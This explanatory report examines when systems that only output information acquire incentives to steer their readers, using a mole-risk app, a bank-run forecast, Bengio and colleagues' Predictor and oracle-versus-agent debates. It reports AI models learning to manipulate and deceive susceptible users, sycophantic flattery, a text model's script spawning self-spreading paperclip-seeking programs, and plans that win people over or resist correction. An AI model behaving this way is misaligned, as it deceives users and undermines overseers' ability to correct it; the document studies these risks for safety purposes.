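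The notation do(*o*) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means setting the output to *o* and asking what follows, rather than observing that the output happened to be *o*. Suppose an app estimates from a photograph how likely a mole is to be malignant. The records will show that people who saw high figures had more surgery, mostly because their moles were worse, but not what a high figure would do to someone with a harmless mole. With do(*o*), the mole stays the same and only the figure changes.

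In the formula, *U* has to depend on what readers do, or on what happens to them, after they receive the output. Without this restriction, we could set *U* to 1 when the display shows the right sum and 0 otherwise, and a calculator would maximize it.

### A mole and two scores

Suppose a mole has a 2 per cent chance of being malignant and the app can display only "2%" or "20%". Of the readers who see "2%", 30 per cent come back within a month. Of those who see "20%", 60 per cent come back, because they are worried.

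One company scores its app on accuracy, using the Brier score from the weather example, in which lower is better. Displaying "2%" gives an expected score of

0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98² = 0.0196,

and displaying "20%" gives

0.98 × 0.20² + 0.02 × 0.80² = 0.052.

This company's app will display "2%". Another company scores its app on return visits, and its app will display "20%".

Readers might instead react the opposite way. Perhaps people who see "20%" go straight to a doctor and forget the app, while reassured people enjoy using it.

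| Figure displayed | Accuracy score (lower is better) | Chance of return, before the swap | Chance of return, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.052 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The accuracy scores stay the same because the mole has not changed, so the accuracy-scored app still displays "2%". The app scored on return visits switches from "20%" to "2%". After the swap, both apps give the correct figure, and someone who checked them against biopsies would find nothing wrong with either. They differ in what they would display if readers reacted differently.

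Most real products mix the two kinds of score. Suppose a third company subtracts the Brier score from a small bonus, *w*, for each return visit. Its app can display any figure, and the chance of a return rises linearly from 0.3 when the app displays 2 per cent to 0.6 when it displays 20 per cent. The best figure to display is about 0.02 + 0.83*w*, which is 2.8 per cent for a bonus of 0.01 and 6.2 per cent for a bonus of 0.05. A small bonus does little damage, but any bonus above zero makes the best figure depend on how readers react.

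### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general version of this swap. It defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

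Thermostats are a less clear case. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat alone would not adapt and would still switch the heater on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training reinforces those that earn a reward. The trained system usually behaves the same way when the world changes, but the training process would produce different behavior.

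The app scored on return visits works like this too. The day after the swap it still displays "20%", and it switches only after the company retrains it on the new visits. Kenton and colleagues think we should usually include the creation process when we look for goal-directed behaviour, since simple agents get much of their direction from it. So the defender's condition has to cover training as well as choosing. A more capable system might not need retraining. If its input mentioned that readers had begun to distrust high figures, it might work out at once which figure would now bring them back.

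Applied strictly, the definition also counts the accuracy-scored app, together with its training, as an agent. If the company rewarded errors instead, training would produce errors. Kenton and colleagues likewise classify a component that only predicts rewards as an agent whose aim is to make its predictions match the rewards. So asking whether something is an agent doesn't distinguish the two apps. We have to ask which effects the system adapts to, and Kenton and colleagues say that adaptation can also be used to test whether a system is trying to influence some particular thing. In the defender's condition, that thing is the reader's response.

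### Reading the incentive off a diagram

A causal diagram can often answer the same question before anyone builds the system. Each arrow means that one thing directly influences another. For the app scored on accuracy, the diagram is

reader's reaction ← figure → score ← mole,

and for the app scored on return visits it is

figure → reader's reaction → return visit → score.

Under a definition Tom Everitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, a system in such a diagram has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the system's decision to its score. The reader's reaction lies on such a path only when the company counts return visits. In the accuracy diagram, the figure still affects the reader, who may lose sleep over it, but no path leads from the reader's reaction to the score.

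Kenton and colleagues' method can also separate what a system's score rewards for its own sake from what it rewards as a means. To test whether the app's training favours worry for its own sake, we cut the link between worry and return visits. If worried readers were no likelier to return than calm ones, training would stop favouring figures that worry people. Training therefore favours worry only as a means to return visits.

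These diagrams can mislead. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends content, which might push users toward extreme views because people with extreme views click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues had suggested scoring the system on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks. In their diagram the user's changed opinions don't lie on the path to the score, so they judged the design safe. But companies commonly build such a model from records of past users. If recommendations had changed those users' opinions differently, the model would predict different clicks, and the system would learn to recommend different things. So the system still adapts to how its recommendations change people, although the diagram shows no path for that influence.

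The mole app could have the same fault. Its owner might stop counting return visits and instead use a model trained on last year's visits to estimate how likely each reader is to return. Current readers' behaviour would not affect the score, but the app would keep displaying "20%" because the model has learned that "20%" brought people back.

Dividing a system into parts can hide the incentive too. Suppose one program predicts how likely a reader is to return after each possible figure, and its developers score it only on the accuracy of these predictions. A second program displays the figure with the highest prediction. The predictor isn't rewarded for return visits, and the second program only acts on its predictions, but together they do exactly what the app scored on return visits does. Kenton and colleagues discuss a standard reinforcement learning design with this structure and show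 that a diagram that treats only the predictor as an agent leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence its rewards.

### Answers that don't depend on the reader's plans

The condition also directly answers the strong conclusion that an information-only system is as dangerous as an agent. The user mattmacdermott gave this reply in the LessWrong discussion of Scientist AI. He is presumably the Matt MacDermott who co-wrote both *Discovering Agents* and the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues. He was responding to the idea that people must either ignore an oracle's answers entirely or accept that it is as much an agent as any other system.

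He calls this claim clearly untrue. Powerful agents are worrying because they select their outputs to cause certain outcomes even when people try to prevent those outcomes, so their outputs have to change when people's plans change. An oracle's outputs follow a criterion, something like truth, that doesn't depend on how people will respond. If people respond differently, the same answers will have different results.

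This explains why the condition makes harm worse, which any repair to the argument must do. Readers can allow for a fixed bias. Someone who knows that The Weather Channel used to say 20 per cent when the chance of rain was about 5 per cent could read "20" as "5". Suppose readers of the mole app become suspicious and halve every figure. The accuracy-scored app still displays "2%", so they wrongly believe the risk is 1%. But retraining the other app on return visits would push it toward "40%", which now worries people as much as "20%" used to, so halving the figures would no longer protect them.

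The reply assumes that the builders have made an oracle of this kind, and mattmacdermott grants that people could make one more agentic by connecting it to the world in a feedback loop. The reply also sets aside self-fulfilling forecasts, although Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, count an oracle's ability to manipulate the world through its answers as a major concern.

### A spectrum of training signals

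In the same discussion, mattmacdermott argues that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when the training signal depends more on outcomes, when it measures those outcomes over longer periods, when the feedback loop between the system and the world is tighter, and when more of the world lies between the system and the outcome.

He puts a system trained on a measure such as a company's stock price, taking many actions a second over several years, at the top of this spectrum. He thinks a competent system trained this way is almost certain to be a powerful agent. Reinforcement learning for current language models comes many steps lower, because it rewards outcomes but over shorter tasks with less contact with the outside world. Systems whose training signal depends directly on their outputs, and not on what those outputs cause, are at the bottom. The accuracy-scored mole app belongs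 there. The one scored on return visits is somewhere in between, because the outcome arrives within a month and depends on one person's decision.

A system low on the spectrum could still be an agent. Training could produce one by accident, and he says nobody understands training well enough to rule this out. A system could also learn to copy one at the top of the spectrum. The training signal would then depend only on how closely the outputs match, but the copied outputs were chosen for their effects.

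Something similar may happen when language models learn to predict human writing. A model trained on many letters by confidence tricksters will tend to continue such a letter with the kind of sentence a trickster would choose to win the reader's trust. Its training did not use readers' responses, but those responses had already shaped the letters. If people fell for different lies, tricksters would write different letters, and the model would learn from those instead. On Kenton and colleagues' test, the tricksters are therefore part of the process that created the model.

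Another commenter pointed out that training at the bottom of the spectrum may also need more computing power to reach a given level of ability. If computing power itself makes agency more likely, some of the benefit disappears. He thought it might take experiments to find the net effect.

### Training that ignores consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for keeping a system at the bottom of this spectrum. It develops the Predictor, a component of Scientist AI that takes a question and returns a probability. The paper calls the Predictor disinterested because its training gives it no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. The interviewer Wiblin made a similar point to Bengio by comparing Scientist AI to a weather model, which doesn't care what the weather is. The comparison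 makes the task look easier than it is, because the Predictor would also answer questions about people who read its answers and may act on them.

The Predictor's training starts from a fixed set of data and a prior, which gives the probabilities of possible explanations before the data are taken into account. Together these determine the posterior, the probabilities the explanations should have given the data. Training rewards the Predictor only for coming closer to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call such training consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in the scoring, the updates or the choice between saved versions may favour a Predictor because of the actual, expected or desired effects of its answers.

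For the mole app, this rules out training on return visits or on a model's predictions of return visits, which was the loophole in the recommendation example. It also rules out selecting for good consequences, so a company could not release two versions and keep the one whose users stayed healthier. Nor could it choose between them by measuring the accuracy of their answers after release, because measured accuracy can depend on how readers react. Suppose the company learns whether a mole was malignant only from readers who come back, and counts no error for the others. An answer so alarming that readers go straight to hospital and never return would then get a perfect score.

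The Predictor may still learn to *predict* consequences. Given a query about how likely a reader is to return after seeing "20%", it should output the correct probability, say 0.6. Training has rewarded it for estimating that probability accurately, not for raising it. If the company later records which readers returned, it can add those records to the data for a new round of training as outcomes to predict.

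Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. Roughly, if the prior does not distinguish between two possible futures, training must treat them alike. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published probability of an upward step makes that step more likely. Before anything is published, positive and negative numbers are mirror images. A Predictor that respects this symmetry can push the number up at 4 only if it pushes it down equally hard at −4. It therefore can't steer the number to 5, since that would mean pushing up at both. It could still steer the number to 0, because pushing down at 4 and up at −4 is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they have not worked out.

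The complete system does take consequences into account in one place, a guardrail around the Predictor. The guardrail compares the predicted chance of a specified harm if the answer goes out with the chance if the system gives no answer, and withholds the answer if answering would raise that chance too much. Under the formula at the start of this section, this counts as selecting an output for its downstream effects. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail is intentionally sensitive to consequences. They want any such selection to follow written rules that people can audit, rather than arise unnoticed in training.

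### The safety bound and its assumptions

Even with an honest target, training could stop at an imperfect Predictor that happened to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous Predictor as one that, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than an agreed amount over its whole period of use. They then prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

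The definitions of *R* and *C* group all possible Predictors into bands by their distance from the posterior, as measured by the training score. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If no band starts with more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion, and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

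The proof is short because the result is an average over the bands. The argument depends on *C* and *R* being small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect *C* to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing toward dangerous Predictors, and *R* to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to pass 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

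Bengio and colleagues add that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. This matters because a Predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery never hurts anyone might pass all 10,000 messages because of that one misconception, and the share of such Predictors could be much closer to one in a hundred. The bound would still hold, but it would provide little reassurance. Researchers could test for this by training many Predictors and searching among those with similar scores for dangerous ones. As they say, finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

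The argument also assumes that the prior and the data are neutral, meaning nobody chose them to push the Predictor toward some outcome. It assumes that an ideal Predictor, one that matched the posterior exactly, would be safe behind the guardrail. The data must also mark which statements are facts and which are claims, so that the system learns "this author wrote that the mole was harmless" without taking the claim as fact. This is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating the tricksters' letters. The paper lists what a process for marking the data must achieve but does not supply one.

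The LessWrong commenter who doubted the contrast between chess players and classifiers had raised a related worry about the 2025 proposal, that several models of the world might fit the data equally well and a very powerful system could choose between them without anyone noticing. The posterior weighs all the models instead of picking one, so a real Predictor would have this freedom only if it failed to match the posterior exactly, and *C* and *R* are supposed to cover that failure.

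The bound concerns steering that begins inside the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues say it does not cover misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, malicious inputs designed to confuse the system, agents that people build on top of the Predictor, or groups of interacting Predictors.

### Models trained on their users' feedback

Language models are already trained partly on people's reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more common. According to Bengio and colleagues, this explicitly rewards outputs for their downstream effects on the evaluators' preferences. The reward may be close to an accuracy score if the evaluators are paid raters who check facts, but it is closer to a count of return visits if they are users seeking advice and hoping for good news.

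In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (ICLR 2025), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

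This is close to the mole example with both sets of reactions present at once. The models answered people differently depending on what those people would reward, so they were adapting to their readers' responses. An average can also be falsely reassuring here, since a tester who sampled a hundred conversations might see two bad ones. Additional safety training and automated filtering helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what this reward can teach a model but not how often real people would reward manipulation.

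In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed. But it resembles the third company's app, where the score mostly measured something else, and adding a reward for users' reactions was enough to shift the answers.

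Flattery of this kind, called sycophancy, can do harm. Bengio and colleagues cite *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) when discussing vulnerable users who receive unwarranted support for dangerous beliefs or plans. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic model became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on these reactions, but their results suggest that such training would favour sycophancy, because people preferred the answers that were worse for them.

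### A condition that search engines also meet

Search rankings trained on clicks are also optimized over downstream effects, yet search companies can change or switch them off whenever they like. Such optimization is therefore not enough for the loss of control that people fear from agents.

Part of the reason is the short period over which training assigns reward. Training would make a system resist correction only if outputs that prevent correction received extra reward. Switching off a ranking system would reduce its future clicks, but if training credits each page of results only with the clicks that follow within seconds, a page that somehow discouraged an engineer from switching the system off would receive no extra reward. The system also chooses only the order of existing pages, and nothing in its training would lead it to represent engineers at all.

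This begins to look different if the reward changes. Suppose a company trains an assistant on whether each user still has a subscription a year later. The training then rewards answers that make users dependent on the assistant, put them off a competitor or talk them out of complaining. Complaints are one way a company learns that its product needs fixing, and its own staff may be among the users. An assistant with little understanding of people would be unlikely to find such answers, but one as persuasive as the models that beat the champion debaters might find them often.

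A defender who wants to keep search engines out of the dangerous category can add that the reward must cover a long period, or that the system must understand its readers well enough to affect whether they correct it. There are independent reasons for either condition, but neither is part of the formula, in which *U* could equally be the number of clicks in the next minute or a company's revenue over the next ten years.

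## Plans and self-fulfilling forecasts, two hard cases for the optimization reply

Asking what each company scored was enough to judge the mole apps, but plans and forecasts are harder. A planning program chooses actions for their effects, even if it describes them plainly to the reader. Some forecasts change what they predict, so a company that scores only accuracy may still be scoring its readers' behaviour.

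### Karnofsky's planning program

Karnofsky sketched his planning program in a dialogue with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, and *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* reproduces it. In words, it has five steps:

1. Work out what the user wants and turn it into a score for outcomes.
2. Go through every possible action and predict its outcome from a large, fixed body of data.
3. Score each predicted outcome.
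4. Keep the action with the highest score.
5. Report that action to the user.

He pictured the report as something like the Google Maps display. It would break the action into parts and show what to expect at different times and under different conditions.

The three middle steps are the formula from the previous section, with an action in place of an output:

the action *a* that maximizes E[*U*(*W*) given do(*a*)].

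This calculation leaves out the effect of the report. A program that also optimized its report would use the original formula, with the report as the output.

A discussion under *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong's answer to Karnofsky, uses the example of a bridge to distinguish these two searches. Suppose a town council wants a sturdy bridge, and the program has two designs to choose from. The figures are invented.

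| Design | Chance it is sturdy if the council builds it | Chance the council builds it after an honest report | Chance the town gets a sturdy bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truss | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Elegant arch | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Karnofsky's program reports the truss because it scores the bridge designs without considering whether the council will build them. A program that scores its reports by the chance that they lead to a sturdy bridge recommends the arch, but a dishonest report could score higher still. If leaving out the cost of the truss raised the chance that the council builds it to 0.90, the town's chance of a sturdy bridge would be 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, the highest of any option. The council would then be choosing the better bridge without knowing its price.

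### Yudkowsky's objections to the program

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build the program as written. It leaves out how to understand what the user wants, model the world, find a good plan without trying every action, and explain the plan. Even route planners don't check every route. On a large map, a program may use a faster, approximate search method that guarantees only that its route is no longer than a known multiple of the shortest one. The route the driver sees then depends partly on how the program searches.

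The explaining step in Karnofsky's program bears on the optimization reply. In the "cheapest cure" example, a prognosis of certain death leads the patient to suicide. Karnofsky's program, taken literally, would not produce that prognosis. It might well find that suicide is the cheapest action, but it would then report "suicide", and the patient would ignore it. To arrive at the prognosis, a program has to compare possible sentences by what the patient will do after reading them.

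Yudkowsky claims that users' demands for understandable plans will lead the builders to such a program anyway. This is a prediction about engineering, and it doesn't follow from the five steps. A rule can take readers into account without adapting to what they will decide. An editor might limit sentences to 20 words because people follow short sentences more easily, but the limit is the same whether the council is for the truss or against it. Yudkowsky has a stronger case when the rule measures something about the reader, such as how closely the reader's beliefs end up matching the facts, because a program can raise that measure by changing the facts.

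### Plans that people have to carry out

Armstrong's main argument in *Tools versus agents* works even if nobody optimizes the report. He imagines a plan that begins "First, kill Abdul. Then kill Beatrice. Then kill Claude." An agent could carry it out, but he argues that a tool could not usefully propose it, because people would become suspicious after a death or two and stop. A tool that looks for plans that work will therefore find plans that people won't or can't stop. Armstrong concludes that we are asking the AI for plans that are "ultimately seductive to the human race".

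Whether this follows depends on something the five steps leave open, namely what the program assumes about people when it predicts an action's outcome.

| What the prediction assumes | What happens to the murder plan | Which plans score well |
|---|---|---|
| People carry out every step | It may score well, and the reader rejects it | Plans that would work if everyone obeyed |
| People start the plan, then react as they really would | It scores badly, because people stop | Plans that nobody stops |
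| People read the report, then decide | It scores badly, because nobody starts | Plans and reports that win people over |

Google Maps roughly makes the first assumption, since it plans a route as if the driver will follow it. Armstrong's argument needs the second or third. Under the second, the program never compares reports, but it does select plans partly for their influence on the people who carry them out, who may include the reader.

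There are good reasons to build a planner that accounts for whether people will follow its plans. A physiotherapist could prescribe three hours of exercises a day, which would work if patients did them, or twenty minutes, which patients actually do. A planner that assumed patients would comply would recommend the three hours and be useless. One that accounts for how people behave would recommend the twenty minutes, and that isn't manipulation. But the search can't distinguish a plan that people stick to because it suits them from one they stick to because it has misled them, since both just have a higher chance of being finished.

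One commenter on Armstrong's post saw an advantage here. A program that takes people's reactions into account won't propose "kill all humans", because the operators would reject it. That is true of plans whose nature is obvious, but it doesn't help with the long plans Armstrong expects from a superintelligent system, which people can judge only by the system's summaries.

He adds a more speculative worry. The program might predict how people will react to its list of plans, revise the list to account for that reaction, predict again, and so on. The only list that this process leaves unchanged might contain a single plan so attractive that people feel compelled to take it. He says this may not happen.

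In a later post, *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, a very good plan will be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This is because the best plan makes the best use of the user's resources, and the AI is one of them. The plan need not spell this out. It might only arrange matters so that people keep coming back for advice and keep following it.

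In the comments, a critic replied that nobody who asks Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells gets the route to Timbuktu, and that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create agents, because agents don't stop. The answer was that a program can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be one that creates an agent. This seems right, because an instruction to stop limits what the program does after reporting, not what it may recommend. It is less clear that a real planner would recommend such a plan, since it would need a detailed model of itself, and its users would have to be unable to see what they were being told to build. The commenters concluded only that the argument holds in a toy example and that nobody had shown how far it extends.

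### Veedrac's paperclip script

Veedrac's LessWrong post *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story in which no program plans anything in Karnofsky's sense. A deliberately limited language model predicts text, keeps no memory between answers, and can do no more thinking than a person could in about ten seconds. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model names some online shops. The user asks for a better way, and the model replies with a few lines of code. The code prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it to write a program for each idea, and runs every program.

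In one ending, the user reads the code and decides not to run it. In the other, the user runs it, and some of the resulting programs rewrite the code that launched them, spread across the available computers and organize themselves into a system that pursues paperclips without limit.

Training rewarded the model for predicting text and giving good answers, not for building such a system, but a script that puts a capable model to work is, in a narrow sense, a good answer to the question. Veedrac concludes that the danger lies in being very good at general tasks, because that brings dangerous things within reach. Agents are the most accessible of those things, which is why Veedrac calls them the tiger's teeth. Similarly, a participant in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that the problem lies in the difficulty of searching for powerful plans, though people look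 for it in the AI that decides and acts. It therefore also arises for an oracle that only outputs plans.

The script doesn't fit neatly into any of this report's three routes to harm. It isn't misuse, because the user meant no harm, and it isn't steering, because the model didn't choose the code for its effect on the user. It comes closest to error, since the user presumably wanted paperclips within reason, but the code does just what it appears to do.

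Several commenters on *Optimality is the tiger* were unconvinced. One said that it read more like a story than an argument, and objected to separating the power to optimize from agency, because in practice people have to think while they carry out a plan as well as before they start. Someone who works out every step in advance will do badly at the first surprise. Veedrac answered that the actions in the story come one at a time, on demand, and that being able to think of a good next action still differs from taking it.

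I think the commenter is right about plans and that this makes the story more worrying. A plan written once and handed over is a weak substitute for an agent, because the planner never learns how things went. The script instead calls the model repeatedly, so the thinking continues while the programs run. The model still only outputs text. The difference is that the text now goes to a computer, which executes whatever it reads and can send back results.

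Another commenter pointed out that most highly optimized outputs are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might require dangerous capabilities, but the result is only a number on paper. Veedrac replied that the number is safe because it contains so little information, and that a book optimized hard enough would end the world. The post doesn't show that such a book is possible. The point about information is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the bank forecast described below is also a single number and can do harm.

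### Code for a robot

The same difficulty arises without runaway programs. Suppose a warehouse owner asks an oracle which code would make a robot clear the floor fastest, and installs the code it returns without reading it.

The oracle could be completely honest, with its developers scoring it only on whether statements such as "this code clears the floor in 40 minutes" are true. It would give the same code even if the owner had sworn never to install it. By the adaptation test in the previous section, it isn't trying to influence its reader.

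The robot and the oracle together are a different case. If the owner changed the robot's wheels, described the change and asked again, the new code would suit the new wheels. If the fastest way to clear the floor were to push everything through an open loading door, the code would do that. The code is the best of many candidates by a measure of what happens in the warehouse, and it runs there without anyone choosing each step. The owner set that measure by asking for the fastest code, and put the code into action by installing it. Neither step involved a training signal.

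In *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant suggested that any tool becomes an agent if someone replaces every "display the plan" with "execute the plan". Another objected that this treats planning and acting as completely separate. The objection matters for a robot that has to respond to a dropped box, but its owner can meet the objection by asking for code that responds to dropped boxes.

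A person who reads the code first might notice the loading door, but this safeguard weakens as the code gets longer or the owner gets busier. Steven Byrnes saw a similar advantage in oracles. He thought a rogue employee could easily remove the restraints from an agent, while turning an oracle into a free-roaming agent would be harder, though probably not very much harder. He thought the difficulty would depend on how people had built the oracle and controlled access to it.

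### A forecast that causes a bank run

Forecasts raise the problem in a purer form, because a forecast doesn't recommend anything.

Start with rain. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.3 whatever anyone publishes. We can score the forecaster by log loss, which is the log likelihood described earlier with its sign reversed, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Publishing 0.3 gives an expected loss of

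−(0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7) ≈ 0.611.

Publishing 0.05 gives about 0.935, and publishing 0.99 gives about 3.227. As with the Brier score, the honest figure does best.

Suppose a regulator publishes the chance of a bank run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that their bank can't pay them all. If the published figure is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.05. If it is 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw and the chance is 0.99.

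| Published forecast | Chance of a run after people read it | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.199 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.399 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.515 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 |

Two of these forecasts are calibrated, meaning that runs happen as often as the forecasts imply. If the regulator published 0.05 for a hundred such banks, about five would have runs, and if it published 0.99, about 99 would. Neither forecast is an error in the ordinary sense, and a depositor who believed either one would have a true belief.

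They don't score equally well, though. Suppose the regulator tries two versions of its forecasting program, each on a hundred banks. The version that publishes 0.05 has a total loss of about 19.9, and the version that publishes 0.99 has a total loss of about 5.6. An official who chooses the more accurate version will therefore keep the second, which caused 99 bank runs.

The official's score favours whichever outcome is easier to predict, without rewarding runs themselves. A near-certain run is easier to predict than a calm month with a 5 per cent chance of a run. If the bank were safer, and the chance of a run among calm depositors were only 0.5 per cent, the calm forecast would have an expected loss of about 0.031 and would score better. The two forecasts tie when that chance is 1 per cent, because both outcomes are then equally predictable. Selecting for accuracy therefore does no harm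 at very safe banks, but it is dangerous at shakier ones, where people most want a forecast.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues analyzed problems like this in general in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. A predictor is stable if retraining it on the data it brought about would leave it unchanged, and optimal if it has the lowest loss once its own effect is taken into account. In the bank example, both calibrated forecasts are stable, but only 0.99 is optimal.

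The difference matters because developers can reach 0.99 without comparing versions. Suppose the program's first forecast is 0.6, perhaps because of a bad month in its data. Depositors rush, 99 per cent of the banks have runs, and retraining moves the forecast to 0.99. Had the first forecast been 0.4, retraining would have moved it to 0.05. Nobody selected for anything except fit to the latest data, and the first forecast determined how many banks had runs. This isn't steering, because retraining doesn't select between the two results, as an official does when comparing versions by their accuracy after release.

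In a causal diagram, accuracy no longer lies off to one side as it did for the mole:

forecast → depositors' reaction → run → score.

So the defender's formula covers the official's choice, because *U* is accuracy, which depends on what readers do after they receive the output. But the official would sincerely describe the method as scoring forecasts for accuracy, as weather services also do. The cheapest-cure case has the same structure, because the patient's reaction makes the prediction come true.

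### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

One remedy is to score a forecast only when it can't affect anyone. Armstrong calls such a system a counterfactual oracle. Each time the oracle writes an answer, a random device decides whether to seal it. Suppose the device seals one answer in a hundred. Nobody reads a sealed answer until the outcome is known, and then the developers score it. People read the other 99, but the oracle gets no score for those.

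Since only the unread answers count, the best answer is the one that would be right if nobody read it. Suppose that without any forecast the chance of a run is 0.05. A sealed forecast of 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.199, as before. A sealed forecast of 0.99 frightens nobody, and its expected loss is

−(0.05 × ln 0.99 + 0.95 × ln 0.01) ≈ 4.375.

Training now strongly favours the calm forecast. Causing a run cannot raise the oracle's score, because the score never includes runs that the oracle caused.

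The drawback is that the counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody heard its forecast, which is slightly different from what people want to know. Suppose a road has a 0.9 chance of being jammed if no forecast is published, and a 0.1 chance if drivers hear a forecast of 0.5 or more and take another route. The oracle publishes 0.9, drivers avoid the road, and the chance of a jam falls to 0.1. The forecast is a useful warning, but it is wrong for a driver who wants to know whether the road will be clear after everyone has heard it.

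Developers also have to seal some answers and wait to score them. With ten questions a day and one answer in a hundred sealed, they would have about 36 scored answers a year. A question about the economy in ten years would take ten years to score. And sealing an answer removes only that answer's influence. If several forecasters publish figures for the same bank, each might correctly predict in its sealed answers a run that the others cause.

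The method also does little for plans, because people can score a plan by its results only after somebody has read it and carried it out. A counterfactual oracle needs questions whose answers people can check without having used them. Good ones are scarce enough that Armstrong ran a contest for suggestions in 2019, with a $1,000 prize fund.

### Choosing among consistent forecasts

Bengio and colleagues take the opposite approach in their 2026 paper on the Predictor. They treat publishing a forecast as an intervention in the world and ask the system to predict its effects. Here *y* is the event, *x* is the context and *q* is a possible forecast. The Predictor has to answer questions of the form "how likely is *y*, given *x* and do(publish *q*)?" They call a forecast consistent if

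*q* = the Predictor's probability of *y*, given *x* and do(publish *q*).

In other words, the Predictor would still stand behind the figure after allowing for what publishing it does.

In the bank case, a program outside the Predictor could query it with many values of *q*. The Predictor would output 0.05 for every *q* below 0.5 and 0.99 for the rest, so the program would find two consistent forecasts, 0.05 and 0.99. The Predictor's training doesn't determine which one to publish. Consequence-invariant training rules out the kind of score that favoured 0.99 in the official's comparison.

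The outside program, which Bengio and colleagues call a scaffold, has to choose by explicit, audited criteria. Their acceptable criteria include how well a forecast satisfies the consistency equation, calibration on the fixed training data, and the predicted chance of a harmful event. Both candidate forecasts for this bank satisfy the equation exactly, so the first criterion can't decide between them. If the people in charge have named a bank run as the harmful event, the last criterion favours 0.05.

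The guardrail, which gives a second check, measures the risk of harm by the logarithm of the odds. With no forecast, the odds of a run are 0.05 to 0.95, with a logarithm of −2.94. Publishing a forecast of 0.99 makes the odds 0.99 to 0.01, with a logarithm of 4.60. This is an increase of about 7.5, so any reasonable limit would block the forecast. Publishing 0.05 leaves the odds unchanged.

There may also be no consistent forecast. For the road, publishing any figure below 0.5 makes the true chance 0.9, and publishing any figure of 0.5 or more makes it 0.1. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold publish a figure that comes close to satisfying the equation. The closest is 0.5, which is 0.4 above the resulting chance of 0.1. Refusing to answer would be more honest, although drivers might prefer the warning.

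The proposal compares publishing with staying silent, and Bengio and colleagues say that it assumes silence is the cautious option. The bank example shows how that assumption can fail. If a regulator publishes a figure for every bank each month and then leaves one bank out, its depositors will suspect that it is in trouble, and the omission might cause the run.

The Predictor must also correctly predict the effects of forecasts that nobody has published. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions influence outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. It is far from clear that a model could learn from these how frightened depositors behave. If the Predictor wrongly predicted that depositors would ignore forecasts, it would find only one consistent figure, leaving the scaffold no choice to make.

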